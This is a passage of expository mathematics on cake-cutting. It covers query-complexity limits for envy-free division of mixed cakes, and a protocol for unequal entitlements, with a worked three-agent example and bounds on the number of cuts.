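Ann marks the cake after the first slice, Ben after the second and Cara after the third, each at the point where the piece up to the mark is worth −1 to them, a third of the total. If Ann takes the piece up to her mark, Ben values it at 1 and the rest at −4, so he envies her even if he gets exactly half of the rest. If Ben takes the piece up to his mark, Cara envies him for the same reason. If Cara takes the piece up to hers, Ann values it at 3 and the rest at −6, so she envies Cara even if she gets exactly half of the rest.

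The same paper proves that connected envy-free divisions of mixed cakes exist for three agents, and Meunier and Zerbib extended this to four agents and to any prime number. However, in *The Query Complexity of Envy-Free Division*, Farhadi and Hajiaghayi prove that for three or more agents, no protocol can find an envy-free division of every mixed cake with a fixed limit on its expected number of queries, even if shares may consist of many fragments. This remains true even if every agent values the whole cake at 1, the protocol only has to succeed with some fixed probability, and it may leave a fixed amount of envy below 1.

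The proof uses an adversary that hides a last stretch of cake which every acceptable division must split. When the referee questions Ann, the adversary leaves her values unchanged and moves the start of the stretch to the right of every point the question has revealed. It makes the newly exposed cake bad for Ben and Cara, and adds enough good value to the end of the cake to keep their totals at 1. If a protocol stops after a fixed number of queries, the adversary can also move the stretch beyond all the final cuts. One agent then gets the whole stretch, and at least one other agent envies her too much. For randomised protocols, the proof repeats this step, and each time a further fraction of the possible random choices fails.

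The theorem doesn't imply that any single cake takes infinitely many queries. It depends on good and bad values that can grow without limit while cancelling to 1, so a bounded protocol may still exist for cakes on which the total amounts of good and bad are limited. Proportional shares are much easier to find, because Kuhn's method needs a number of queries that depends only on n.

### Unequal entitlements

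Partners who invested different sums, or heirs left different fractions of an estate, are entitled to unequal shares. Let agent i have a whole-number claim dᵢ, and let D be the sum of all the claims. A division is *weighted proportional* if vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ (dᵢ/D)·vᵢ(C) for every agent i.

The simplest method is to replace each agent by dᵢ copies of herself and divide the cake equally among the copies. This is wasteful when the ratio of the claims doesn't reduce to small whole numbers. For claims of 501 and 499, the referee would have to run a protocol for a thousand agents. *The complexity of cake cutting with unequal shares* (Cseh and Fleiner, 2017) gives a protocol that needs at most 2(n − 1)⌈log₂ D⌉ marks, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For these claims, the limit is 20 marks.

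Each agent marks the point that divides the cake as nearly in half as whole-number claims allow. The referee adds up the agents' claims in the order of their marks from left to right, and cuts at the mark of the agent whose claim brings the sum up to the left part's total. That agent may have to split her claim and take part on both sides. The procedure then repeats on each side.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara have claims of 1, 3 and 1 on the example cake, so they are entitled to 12, 36 and 12. Since D is 5, they divide the cake 2 to 3, and each marks where the left part would be worth 24. Their marks are at 2.4, 3.4 and 4.2. Ann's claim is less than 2, and adding Ben's brings the total to 4, so the referee cuts at Ben's mark, 3.4. Ann and Ben share the left part with a claim of 1 each, and Ben and Cara share the right part with claims of 2 and 1.

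On the left, Ann marks half at 1.7 and Ben at 2.2, so Ann takes [0, 1.7]. On the right, Cara marks a third at about 4.57 and Ben at 4.6, so Cara takes the piece up to her mark.

| | Entitled to | Share | Own value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 12 | [0, 1.7] | 17 |
| Ben | 36 | [1.7, 3.4] and [4.57, 6] | 39.8 |
| Cara | 12 | [3.4, 4.57] | 14.3 |

This took seven marks, and the limit is twelve. An honest agent is guaranteed her share because she always goes to a side that she values at least as much as the claims assigned to it require. Ben, whose mark decided the first cut, values the two sides at exactly 24 and 36. Cseh and Fleiner also prove that every deterministic protocol needs Ω(n log D) queries, so theirs is optimal up to a constant factor.

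When entitlements are unequal, someone may have to receive separate pieces, as Ben did. Suppose a cake has three equal slices, and Ann is entitled to 55% of it and Ben to 45%. Ann wants only the two outer slices, which she values equally, and Ben wants only the middle one. Ann needs some of both outer slices and Ben needs some of the middle one, so they need at least two cuts. Segal-Halevi (2018), in *Cake-Cutting with Different Entitlements*, extends this example to show that n agents may need at least 2n − 2 cuts, twice as many as with equal entitlements. He also proves that O(n log n) cuts are always enough, and conjectures that 2n − 2 are. The simplest case he could not settle has three agents entitled to 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7 of the cake.
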